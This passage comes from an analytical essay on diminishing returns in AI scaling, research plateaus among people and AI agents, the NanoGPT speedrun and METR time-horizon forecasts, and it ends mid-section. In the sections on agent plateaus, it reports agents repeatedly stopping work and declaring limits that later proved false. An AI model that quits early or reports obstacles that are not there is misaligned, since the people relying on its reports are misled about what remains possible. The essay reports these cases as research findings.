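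### The price of a lower ImageNet error

Thompson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to benchmarks, using 1,058 papers. On ImageNet, the logarithm of the error fell by 0.11 for each unit rise in the logarithm of computing power, so halving the error would take about $2^9$, or 500, times as much computing power. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9. Computing power explained 43% of the differences in performance between models.

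They also projected the cost of lower error rates. Reducing the error rate from 11.5%, the level at the time, to 5% would take 100,000 times the computing power and about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would take around $10^{20}$ dollars. They gave these figures to show how much methods had to improve and did not expect anyone to spend that much.

These projections are very sensitive to the exponent. The 100,000-fold figure matches a second estimate, based on processors and training time, in which computing power rises with about the 14th power of performance. With the 9th power, cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes only about 1,800 times as much computing power. A formula in which computing power rises exponentially with performance fitted past results about equally well, and it gives a cost of $10^{19}$ dollars for reaching 5% error.

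The ImageNet formula also has no term for irreducible error, although wrong and ambiguous labels surely cause some. If they caused 5 percentage points of the 11.5% error, the measured slope of 0.11 would correspond to an exponent of about 0.19 for the reducible error. Returns on the actual task would then be better than the chart suggests.

### What better methods change

Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power on ImageNet. A method that makes training $m$ times as efficient replaces $C$ with $mC$ in the formula, which reduces the constant $A$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. With $b = 0.18$, tripling efficiency removes about 18% of the reducible loss, and removing the same share of what remains requires tripling efficiency again.

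A method that raised $b$ would be much more valuable, because its advantage would grow with scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponents of current language models follow from general features of their design and barely depend on the data or architectural details. If so, most research on these models can only improve the constants, though Liu and Gore hope that understanding the causes will reveal designs with better exponents. The optimizers that Wen, Hall and colleagues re-tested show no sign of improving the exponent, since their advantage shrank as models grew.

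Improvements in the constants can still add up. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On four of the six, limits estimated from earlier models held for later ones. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so later models could score higher with the same amount of pretraining. Of the areas tested, mathematics is the one where new methods applied after pretraining were still clearly raising scores.

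### When one power law is not enough

Some scaling curves have an inflection point. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a common pattern in which performance stays near its initial level before following a power law. Arithmetic is a well-known example, because a model may get almost every sum wrong until it is large enough.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together to describe such curves. With one break, and with symbols matched to the earlier formula, theirs is

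$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-b_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-b_1 f}$$

The exponent is about $b_0$ when computing power is far below $d$, and about $b_0 + b_1$ when it is far above. The constant $f$ sets how gradually the exponent changes. If $b_0 = 0$, the curve starts flat and then falls, which makes an S when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With more breaks, the formula can also describe double descent, in which performance worsens as models grow and then improves again.

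A formula with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested their formula's predictions at larger scales than those used to fit it. It was the most accurate formula on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best was the most accurate on 14% and 10%. It describes scaling better than a single power law, but it cannot locate a break that does not yet affect the data.

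### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning is closely related. If $R$ is the share of problems solved, $R_0$ its starting value and $R_{\max}$ its ceiling, their formula makes the remaining gap

$$R_{\max} - R(C) = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^{B}}$$

Far above the midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law with exponent $B$. The top of this S is therefore ordinary power-law scaling. The slow start makes the curve an S, but Khatri and colleagues usually left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time because the fits were more stable without them.

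They fitted one run up to 50,000 hours and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000, which is only twice as far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found predictions reliable up to twice the fitted computing power in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. It adds that the plateau usually appears far beyond the range of most training runs, so the estimated ceiling for many of them is a guess.

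Expanding reinforcement learning also added little to total training compute at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there raises total training compute by about a third, but the next tenfold increase more than triples it. Ord (2025) argues in *How well does RL scale?* that the returns are also poor, and that most of the gains come from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning on every query.

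*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. Models sometimes abandoned correct answers after thinking for longer, so extra computing power can even have a negative return. But harder problems need longer answers. In the study of large reasoning models, the length of correct answers grew roughly as a power law with the size of the problem, and models with more parameters could handle larger problems.

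### Are these returns poor?

Ord argues that returns to computing power show "poor but predictable scaling". The fullest version of his argument, published by Forethought, begins with OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 used about 70 times the computing power of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. In most areas of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, the required computing power then rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed each year but don't change this relationship.

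Few people dispute that power-law scaling is predictable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to researchers' ability to use cheap small models to predict the performance of expensive large ones, not to the size of the exponents.

Ord's figure of a million has weaker support. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times the computing power. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much, and no amount would halve the total loss from the values in the table above. Ord also treats the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve as a sign of even worse scaling, but irreducible loss alone would produce such a bend. Fifty times the computing power for one halving is still a large increase, so a milder version of his argument holds.

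How much the return appears to fall depends on the scale used to measure it. A loss of 6 corresponds to choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20. The same change is therefore a halving on one scale and a twentyfold improvement on the other, and the loss curve doesn't show which is closer to what users care about. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting ability on real tasks from pretraining loss has proved difficult because tasks scale in such different ways.

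*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the best-known reply, which is about long tasks. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and each step succeeds with probability $p$. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is then

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1 - p}$$

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it doubles $H$ from 69 steps to 138. At 99.9%, $H$ is 693. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models don't have a constant success rate per step and can sometimes correct their mistakes. Ord accepts a similar model in another essay in the same series, which, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, explains agents' failures on longer tasks by a constant chance of failing in each minute of work.

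This reply shows that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal, but the return on extra computing power is still lower than it may suggest. If the error per step shrinks as $C^{-b}$, then task length $H$ grows as $C^{b}$. With $b = 0.18$, a tenfold increase in computing power makes tasks only 1.5 times as long, and doubling their length takes about 50 times as much computing power. Task length still grows exponentially over time, because computing power does.

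Even then, the calculation predicts growth that is too slow. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, $H$ doubles about every 19 months, but METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The rise probably comes only partly from falling pretraining loss, and the rest from sources such as reinforcement learning on long tasks and better supporting software.

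The remaining disagreement is more about money than error rates. If doubling task length takes 50 times the computing power, returns per dollar stay level only if the longer tasks are worth 50 times as much, or if cheaper chips and better methods make up the difference. Ord allows for the first possibility, since an AI that could replace much of human labour would be worth far more than one that is slightly less capable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the smaller example of a $100,000 query, which could be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. In such a case, the loss can barely improve even as the research begins to pay for itself.

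## Depleted ideas and stuck researchers within a single line of work

Progress in a research direction can flatten because researchers have already tried their best ideas, even when the test is sound and computing power stays the same. A simple model of this process explains the flattening well, but it doesn't explain the slow start of an S-shaped curve.

### Ideas as draws from a pool

Suppose that every idea in a direction has a fixed quality, and that researchers test ideas in random order. After $n$ tests, each of the $n$ ideas is equally likely to be the best so far. The latest one therefore sets a record with probability $1/n$, and the expected number of records in $N$ tests is

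$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

The first idea tested always counts as a record. Testing 10 ideas gives about 3 records, 100 gives about 5, and 1,000 gives about 7. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds only about 2.3 records.

These counts don't depend on how much ideas vary in quality, but the size of the records does. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 10 ideas scores 91 on average, the best of 100 scores 99, and almost nothing remains to gain. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, records come just as often, but even a late one can be large. In both cases, the expected gain from the next idea after $N$ tests is

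$$\int F(x)^N\,\bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of ideas with quality below $x$. The next idea lifts the best result past $x$ only if all $N$ earlier ideas fell short of $x$ and the new one doesn't. Since $F(x)$ is never more than 1, a larger $N$ can only shrink the result. The marginal return therefore falls from the first idea onward, whatever the mix of good and bad ideas. Plotted against the number of ideas tested, the average curve has no slow opening and so is never an S.

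### Parts that pay only together

Progress starts slowly and then speeds up only if early work makes later work more productive. In the simplest case, a result needs several parts and brings no gain until all are in place. For example, a new kind of network might be useless without a training method that suits it and code that runs it fast enough.

Suppose researchers have an independent 20% chance each month of finding each missing part. The chance that they have found all $k$ parts after $m$ months is $(1 - 0.8^m)^k$.

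| Months | Chance of success if one part is needed (%) | Chance of success if four parts are needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 12 |
| 8 | 83 | 48 |
| 12 | 93 | 75 |
| 16 | 97 | 89 |
| 20 | 99 | 95 |

A direction made up of many one-part results would have a progress curve that flattens from the start. With four parts per result, the curve would be an S, steepest after about six months. A single four-part result would give a flat line and then a jump.

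*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents rewriting a small program to run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated processor. Their best version took 1,201 cycles. One agent then tried a new way of reading the program's data, which took 1,409 cycles on the first attempt and only matched the old version on the second. After the agent added a simplification from another agent's code, the combined version took 1,136 cycles, the largest single improvement of that round. A researcher who kept only changes that helped immediately would have abandoned the new reading method after its first test.

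### One agent and about 100 experiments

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single AI agent spend about ten weeks designing an image classifier. Transformers for images normally compare different positions in a picture, but this transformer could compare only channels, the separate features that a network computes across the whole picture. The agent changed one thing per experiment, kept the change if accuracy rose and reversed it if not. The project used about 2,400 hours of processor time.

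The first phase used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and started from an accuracy of 69.7%.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (points) | Average gain per experiment (points) | Records expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 | 3.81 | 1.6 |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

The last column applies the simple model, with the starting design as the first draw. The model predicts between 3 and 4 records, and the agent set 15. The agent beat the prediction because it modified its best design each time instead of drawing a new one, so small improvements could accumulate. Returns still fell about a hundredfold from the first six experiments to the last 29.

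A single idea accounts for most of that fall. The first experiment added a small feedforward network after each attention step, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked, and accuracy rose by 21.4 points. This was about 80% of the agent's total gain on CIFAR-10. Excluding that gain, the first six experiments were hardly more productive than the next seven.

Accuracy improved less near the end of the phase than the number of kept changes suggests. The last change the agent kept, in experiment 30, raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct answer on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The next 12 experiments all failed.

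Safdar and Saadeldin then kept the same language model but let the agent search research papers and code repositories and change the code as well as the settings. They also required it to base its proposals on published work. Code changes rose from 5% of experiments to 76%. The agent kept 8 of the next 21 changes and raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.6%, which removed 30% of the remaining error. Gains per experiment were about twice those of the long flat stretch. Because the tools, permissions and instructions all changed together, it is impossible to tell from this run which mattered most.

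The agent had used up its good ideas for adjusting settings, but the wider direction still had plenty left. Some of the ideas it had rejected also became useful later. Mixup, which blends training images together, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.8 points when the agent moved to a larger network and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The simple model gives every idea a fixed quality, so it doesn't account for how a change of circumstances can partly replenish the supply of useful ideas.

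In the last phase, on ImageNet, the agent kept only two changes out of 18 attempts, which raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent repeatedly recognised the problem in its notes. It wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same design. Five variations in a row failed, as did one structurally different design, and the researchers stopped the project.

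Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for most of this caution. An agent that must build on its current best design can't return to an earlier branch or combine two changes that help only together. They also saw the agent retreat to small changes every time a bold one failed, which the rules didn't require. The evidence comes from one run of one agent on one problem, so a second run might have levelled off somewhere else. No human worked on the same problem for comparison.

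### Eight identical agents, eight plateaus

For one task in *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of the same agent write a program that visits 40 squares on a grid in as few actions as possible. All eight started from the same point, with the same language model and a budget of about $100 each. Their scores levelled off at values from 68.3 to 100.0, and extra computing power did little to close the gaps. Someone who had seen only the worst run might have concluded that this line of work could not score above about 68.

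To see what the agents were doing during their plateaus, Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which of the agents' submitted programs used similar approaches, then drew a map from its judgments. The map correctly predicted 85% of the judgments that weren't used to make it, compared with 50% for guessing. Each agent's programs tended to cluster in one region, which the researchers call an idea basin. Agents kept refining the approach they had chosen early, even when another copy of the agent had found a much better one.

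The proposed remedy, fork-and-flush, starts with four agents and keeps the best. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it makes four copies of the current agent's files and gives each to an agent with an empty conversation history. Each agent spends about 6% of the budget, and then the best one continues alone.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, from packing shapes to breaking codes, with equal budgets. They rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counts as 0 and the best as 1.

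| Method | Average rescaled score |
|---|---|
| One agent for the whole budget | 0.47 |
| Best of four separate agents | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Cai and colleagues describe this as a 66% improvement over a single agent, but that percentage depends on counting the worst run as zero. In the original units, the average score for packing spheres into a cube rose by only 2%, while the score on a puzzle about drawing rectangles on a grid of dots more than doubled. Uninterrupted agents did better on one task, recovering the secrets behind 200 encryption puzzles, where they solved 155 on average, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush. Some plateaus lower scores far more than others, and a forced restart can interrupt a search that was going well.

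Both halves of the method, clearing the conversation and making copies, improved scores in a comparison on 11 tasks. A single agent averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised the average to 0.55, making copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. On a shape-packing task, three of four fresh copies stayed with the old approach, but the fourth moved to a different region of the map with its first submission. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single agents.

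Telling an agent to pick a different approach made no measurable difference. In each round, two of the four copies received this instruction, and they won 81 of 178 rounds, slightly fewer than half. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had given itself similar instructions but did not follow them.

Restarting only when progress stalled also worked badly. In early trials of this rule, 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the program detected a stall. One reason was that even tiny improvements reset the stall timer, so the program didn't detect a stall when an agent was making small gains in a poor region.

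Agreement between identical agents doesn't prove that a direction is depleted. Cai and colleagues ran three smaller models many times each on logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when every run succeeded or every run failed. So if eight copies of an agent have the same flat curve, they may have found everything in that direction, or they may all be too weak to get started.

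### Continuing or forgetting from the same plateau

Fork-and-flush clears the conversation but keeps all the files. Tan and colleagues also deleted the record of earlier attempts, so agents kept only their best solution. In their most informative experiment, agents that had already plateaued on the rectangle puzzle got 30 more attempts each, either with or without their history.

| Starting point | Gain with history (%) | Gain after forgetting (%) | Cost with history | Cost after forgetting |
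|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6 | 4.5 | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9 | 7.0 | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that could see each other's work | 1.4 | 9.2 | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Both groups had the same model, the same task and the same best solution, so a depleted direction can't explain the difference between them. Forgetting took less compute because a model reprocesses its whole conversation at each turn. These are averages of only three runs, and the results behind the 9.2% average varied a lot (standard deviation 6.9 points).

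As the agents' histories grew, the team's typical change to its program shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning before each attempt fell to about a quarter of its original length. On the processor task, agents working alone spent two thirds of their money on turns that produced no new version. In nearly all of these turns, the agent just reported that it had reached a plateau.

One agent wrote at 1,710 cycles, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later reached 1,644 cycles, and a team that forgot its history reached 1,077. An agent's statement that it has reached a limit is therefore poor evidence that no further improvement is possible.

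Fresh starts have diminishing returns too. On the rectangle puzzle, the average score rose by 11.2% after the first forgetting, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. On the processor task, the improvements were 7.0%, 2.6% and 1.6%. This pattern would arise if the agents were mainly stuck at the first plateau and the direction had few good ideas left by the third. It would also arise if every fresh agent overlooked the same ideas, since they all used the same language model.

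### Depleted directions and stuck searchers

A progress curve can flatten because the direction is depleted, so that nobody could gain much more with its methods. It can also flatten because the person, team or AI agent working on it is stuck, in which case someone else could still make progress. Both explanations are also possible when progress on a benchmark stagnates.

Changing the searcher while keeping the goal and methods the same can show whether the ideas are depleted or the searcher is stuck. If progress resumes, the first searcher was stuck. Otherwise, depletion is more likely, though how much more depends on how different the new searcher is from the old one. Some changes of searcher in the past two years have been much bigger than clearing a conversation.

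Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The starting code was the same each time, so a threefold speed-up was far below the maximum possible. But Anthropic doesn't report how each model's score rose during its run, so Opus 4 may have been stuck or may have run out of time. The human figure also doesn't show whether people got stuck, because it is the time needed to reach a given speed, not the best a person could do. Anthropic also cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, so the comparison between models is more useful than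 the figure of 52.

Mathematics is a clearer test, because any valid argument counts as a proof. When someone proves an old conjecture, we learn that a proof was always available and earlier mathematicians had not found it. The long period without a proof was never strong evidence that none existed. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that the time from a notable conjecture to its proof fits an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. Under that distribution, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries has the same chance of being proved in the next year, about 0.7%, as one posed yesterday.

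At that rate, 100 open problems would produce one solution about every year and a half. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in about six months of 2026, during a wave of results from AI. No earlier year had more than four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with Claude. Human mathematicians had been stuck on these problems, and the 2026 rate was about ninety times the AI Impacts rate, though the comparison is rough because AI Impacts used a different list of conjectures.

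We can learn little about the remaining problems from a count of successes. Willison (2026) made this point in August, when OpenAI spent less than $2,000 each to solve ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number of problems attempted for a larger release in October. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. About 63% of those results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved around 6% of the problems it tried. The other 94% may need a different searcher, more time or mathematics that doesn't exist yet, and we can't tell which from the failures alone.

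Sometimes a problem is listed as open only because nobody has checked whether it was already solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before the main wave of AI results. Some of these changes came from people rediscovering or verifying solutions that were years old. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could also do this kind of literature search once it had access to papers.

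Willison quotes a remark that good, fruitful open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. If they do, the number of famous problems solved each year will fall even if problem-solvers keep improving, just as a curve of benchmark scores flattens when the benchmark runs out of hard questions.

### The NanoGPT speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a longer record, with dates, of people and AI agents working towards one fixed goal. Contestants train a small language model to a set loss on eight processors as fast as they can. The first entry in the official history, from May 2024, took 45 minutes.

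| Date | Record (seconds) | Average cut per month since the previous row (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 2,700 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 214 | 27 |
| March 2026 | 86 | 6 |
| June 2026 | 77 | 3 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 | 14 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 | 83 in one step |

METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work by another 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by another 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

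The steep early part of the curve therefore came largely from a backlog of published ideas. As contestants used up the backlog, they had to invent more ideas themselves, and progress slowed. This is good evidence of depletion, but only of the ideas that were already published. The classification also depends partly on judgment, and the official record leaves out every idea that failed.

The simple model fits the NanoGPT speedrun poorly. If the ideas had been independent draws, setting 77 records would have taken around $10^{33}$ attempts. Contestants needed far fewer because each one started from the previous winner's code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 such improvements from 2025, each of which cut the run time by between half a second and four seconds.

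By March 2026, AI agents shared the credit for four records with human partners. METR judged that none of them involved a deep idea, though it adds that they looked much like recent human records. One agent, Station, noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a mistake in their own code that human contestants had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven research by the company Recursive had set another record, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.3.

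A related contest allows changes only to the optimizer and directly compares those searching for improvements. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 AI models and measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

Some of this spread comes from unequal running times. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 5 about 36%, but Fable 5's run then lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's only 2.9. The supporting software also mattered. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with one program managing its work and 45.8% with another, although the second run lasted longer.

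Prime Intellect found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings. Both habits flatten the progress curve for reasons unrelated to how many good ideas remain.

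The main record time almost halved between June and October 2026, although by June it had been falling by only about 3% a month and a reasonable observer could have called the direction nearly depleted. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in a single step by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of tokens.

Brunborg describes this as a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. That is true if improvement is measured as a ratio, because the new method made training 6.0 times as fast, while the earlier changes since the start of 2025 had together made it 5.4 times as fast. But the earlier changes saved more time, 174 seconds compared with 33. No single change that helped take the record from 214 seconds to 132 had cut the time by more than 8%.

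Whether Brunborg's record revived the old direction or started a new one depends on how broadly the direction is defined. The goal was the same, but looking up hints is arguably a different family of methods from making a network learn faster. If so, Brunborg started a new direction, and the old one may have been close to its limit. However, an earlier record had already used a table of token pairs, which are n-grams of length two. If that record belongs to the old direction, Brunborg's probably does too, and the contestants had been stuck even though a sixfold improvement was still possible in that direction.

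## Whether a bend can be recognised before it has passed

In June 2026, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the NanoGPT speedrun had little room left for improvement. Four months later, one entry made training six times as fast. Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect fast growth to continue when it is about to slow. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and the gap between them becomes large only near the inflection point, which is what a forecaster wants to predict.

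### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

With a floor of zero, the logistic formula becomes

$$S(t) = \frac{U}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Long before the midpoint $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is close to the exponential $E(t) = U e^{k(t - t_0)}$. Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

$$\frac{S}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t - t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{S}{U}$$

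The curve falls short of its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 5% short at 5% of the ceiling and 50% short at the inflection point. The growth rate, $k(1 - S/U)$, drops by the same fraction, so each doubling takes longer.

| Share of the ceiling reached (%) | Value compared with the exponential (%) | Doubling time compared with the start | Time left until the inflection point (in early doubling times) |
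|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.01 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.11 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.0 | passed 2.0 ago |

If any measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, no single measurement could reveal the bend before the inflection point, where a logistic curve is half as high as the exponential it first resembled. Averaging many measurements reveals the bend sooner, but only if their errors are independent.

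The ceiling is even harder to estimate, because a forecaster has to work it out from the shortfall. If the curve has reached a fraction $p$ of its true ceiling, and the forecaster misjudges the exponential by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the estimated ceiling is

$$U_{\text{est}} = U\,\frac{p\,(1 + \varepsilon)}{p + \varepsilon}$$

With a true ceiling of 100, errors of 5% have these effects:

| Share of the ceiling reached (%) | Estimated ceiling if the exponential is 5% too high | Estimated ceiling if the exponential is 5% too low |
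|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | none |
| 10 | 70 | 190 |
| 20 | 84 | 127 |
| 50 | 95 | 106 |

In the first row, a forecaster who puts the exponential 5% too low sees no shortfall and concludes that there is no ceiling. Once the curve is halfway up, the same error barely matters. In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted logistic curves to many simulated, noisy datasets. They also found that the error in the estimated ceiling depends on how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover.

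Better data may not solve the problem. In 2020, Mario Castro and colleagues fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 figures. They could not infer from a slowdown in new infections when infections would peak, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to stop the spread. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time, then the range of predicted outcomes widened very quickly. The same thing happened with artificial data that contained no errors, because tiny differences in the model's parameters led to very different outcomes.

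### METR's time horizon

The best-known dispute about a coming bend in AI progress concerns the 50% time horizon, a measure with no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

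According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task with $t = h$. This curve is logistic in the logarithm of $t$, but it describes one model at one moment, so the shape of progress over time can't be inferred from it.

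A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. An agent with that horizon may also have a much higher or lower chance than 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

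METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth in the horizon. In 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports more recent METR fits, in which horizons double every 188 days over the whole period and every 129 days since 2023.

### An S-curve through 15 models

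In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve but set it aside because the fitted inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

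They compared several curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a curve and the measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves, for base models and reasoning | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves, for base models and reasoning | 512 |
| Two exponentials, for base models and reasoning | 2,875 |

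The S-curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but the comparison is heavily biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted its three parameters to minimise this same error. METR fitted its exponential's two parameters to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts equally for old and new models.

On an unlogged scale, the newest models largely determine how well a curve scores. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so a 10% error is 13.7 minutes, or about 188 when squared. For a model with a horizon of four minutes, typical of early 2024, a 10% error is 0.4 minutes, or 0.16 when squared. The GPT-5 error therefore counts more than 1,000 times as much. A curve can fit most of the years since 2019 badly and still get an excellent score if it passes close to the last few points.

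The bottom row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. A curve made from two exponentials includes a single exponential as a special case, since the reasoning part can shrink to almost nothing. If Ge and colleagues had fitted their curve to minimise squared error, its error could not have been noticeably larger than that of METR's exponential. It is more than eight times as large because they instead fitted the curve to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks.

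All of these errors are also in-sample, meaning each curve is judged on the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison "not fair". They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and that continued exponential growth remained plausible. The version for the 2026 ICML conference has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the aim is not a rigorous forecast.

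A fairer test is whether the curve predicts the results of models that were not used to fit it. The fitted curve passes close to the leading models of 2025. At its inflection point, on June 6 of that year, it would have been between o3, at around 110 minutes, and GPT-5, at 137. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling here must be about four hours.

METR had already published two estimates above four hours when the preprint appeared on February 9, 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, which it added on February 4. Both 95% confidence intervals extend below four hours, so neither estimate was enough to rule out the curve, but both were early signs that it might be wrong.

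### What happens when technologies multiply

The more interesting part of the paper by Ge and colleagues is an explanation of why a trend can look exponential for years and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

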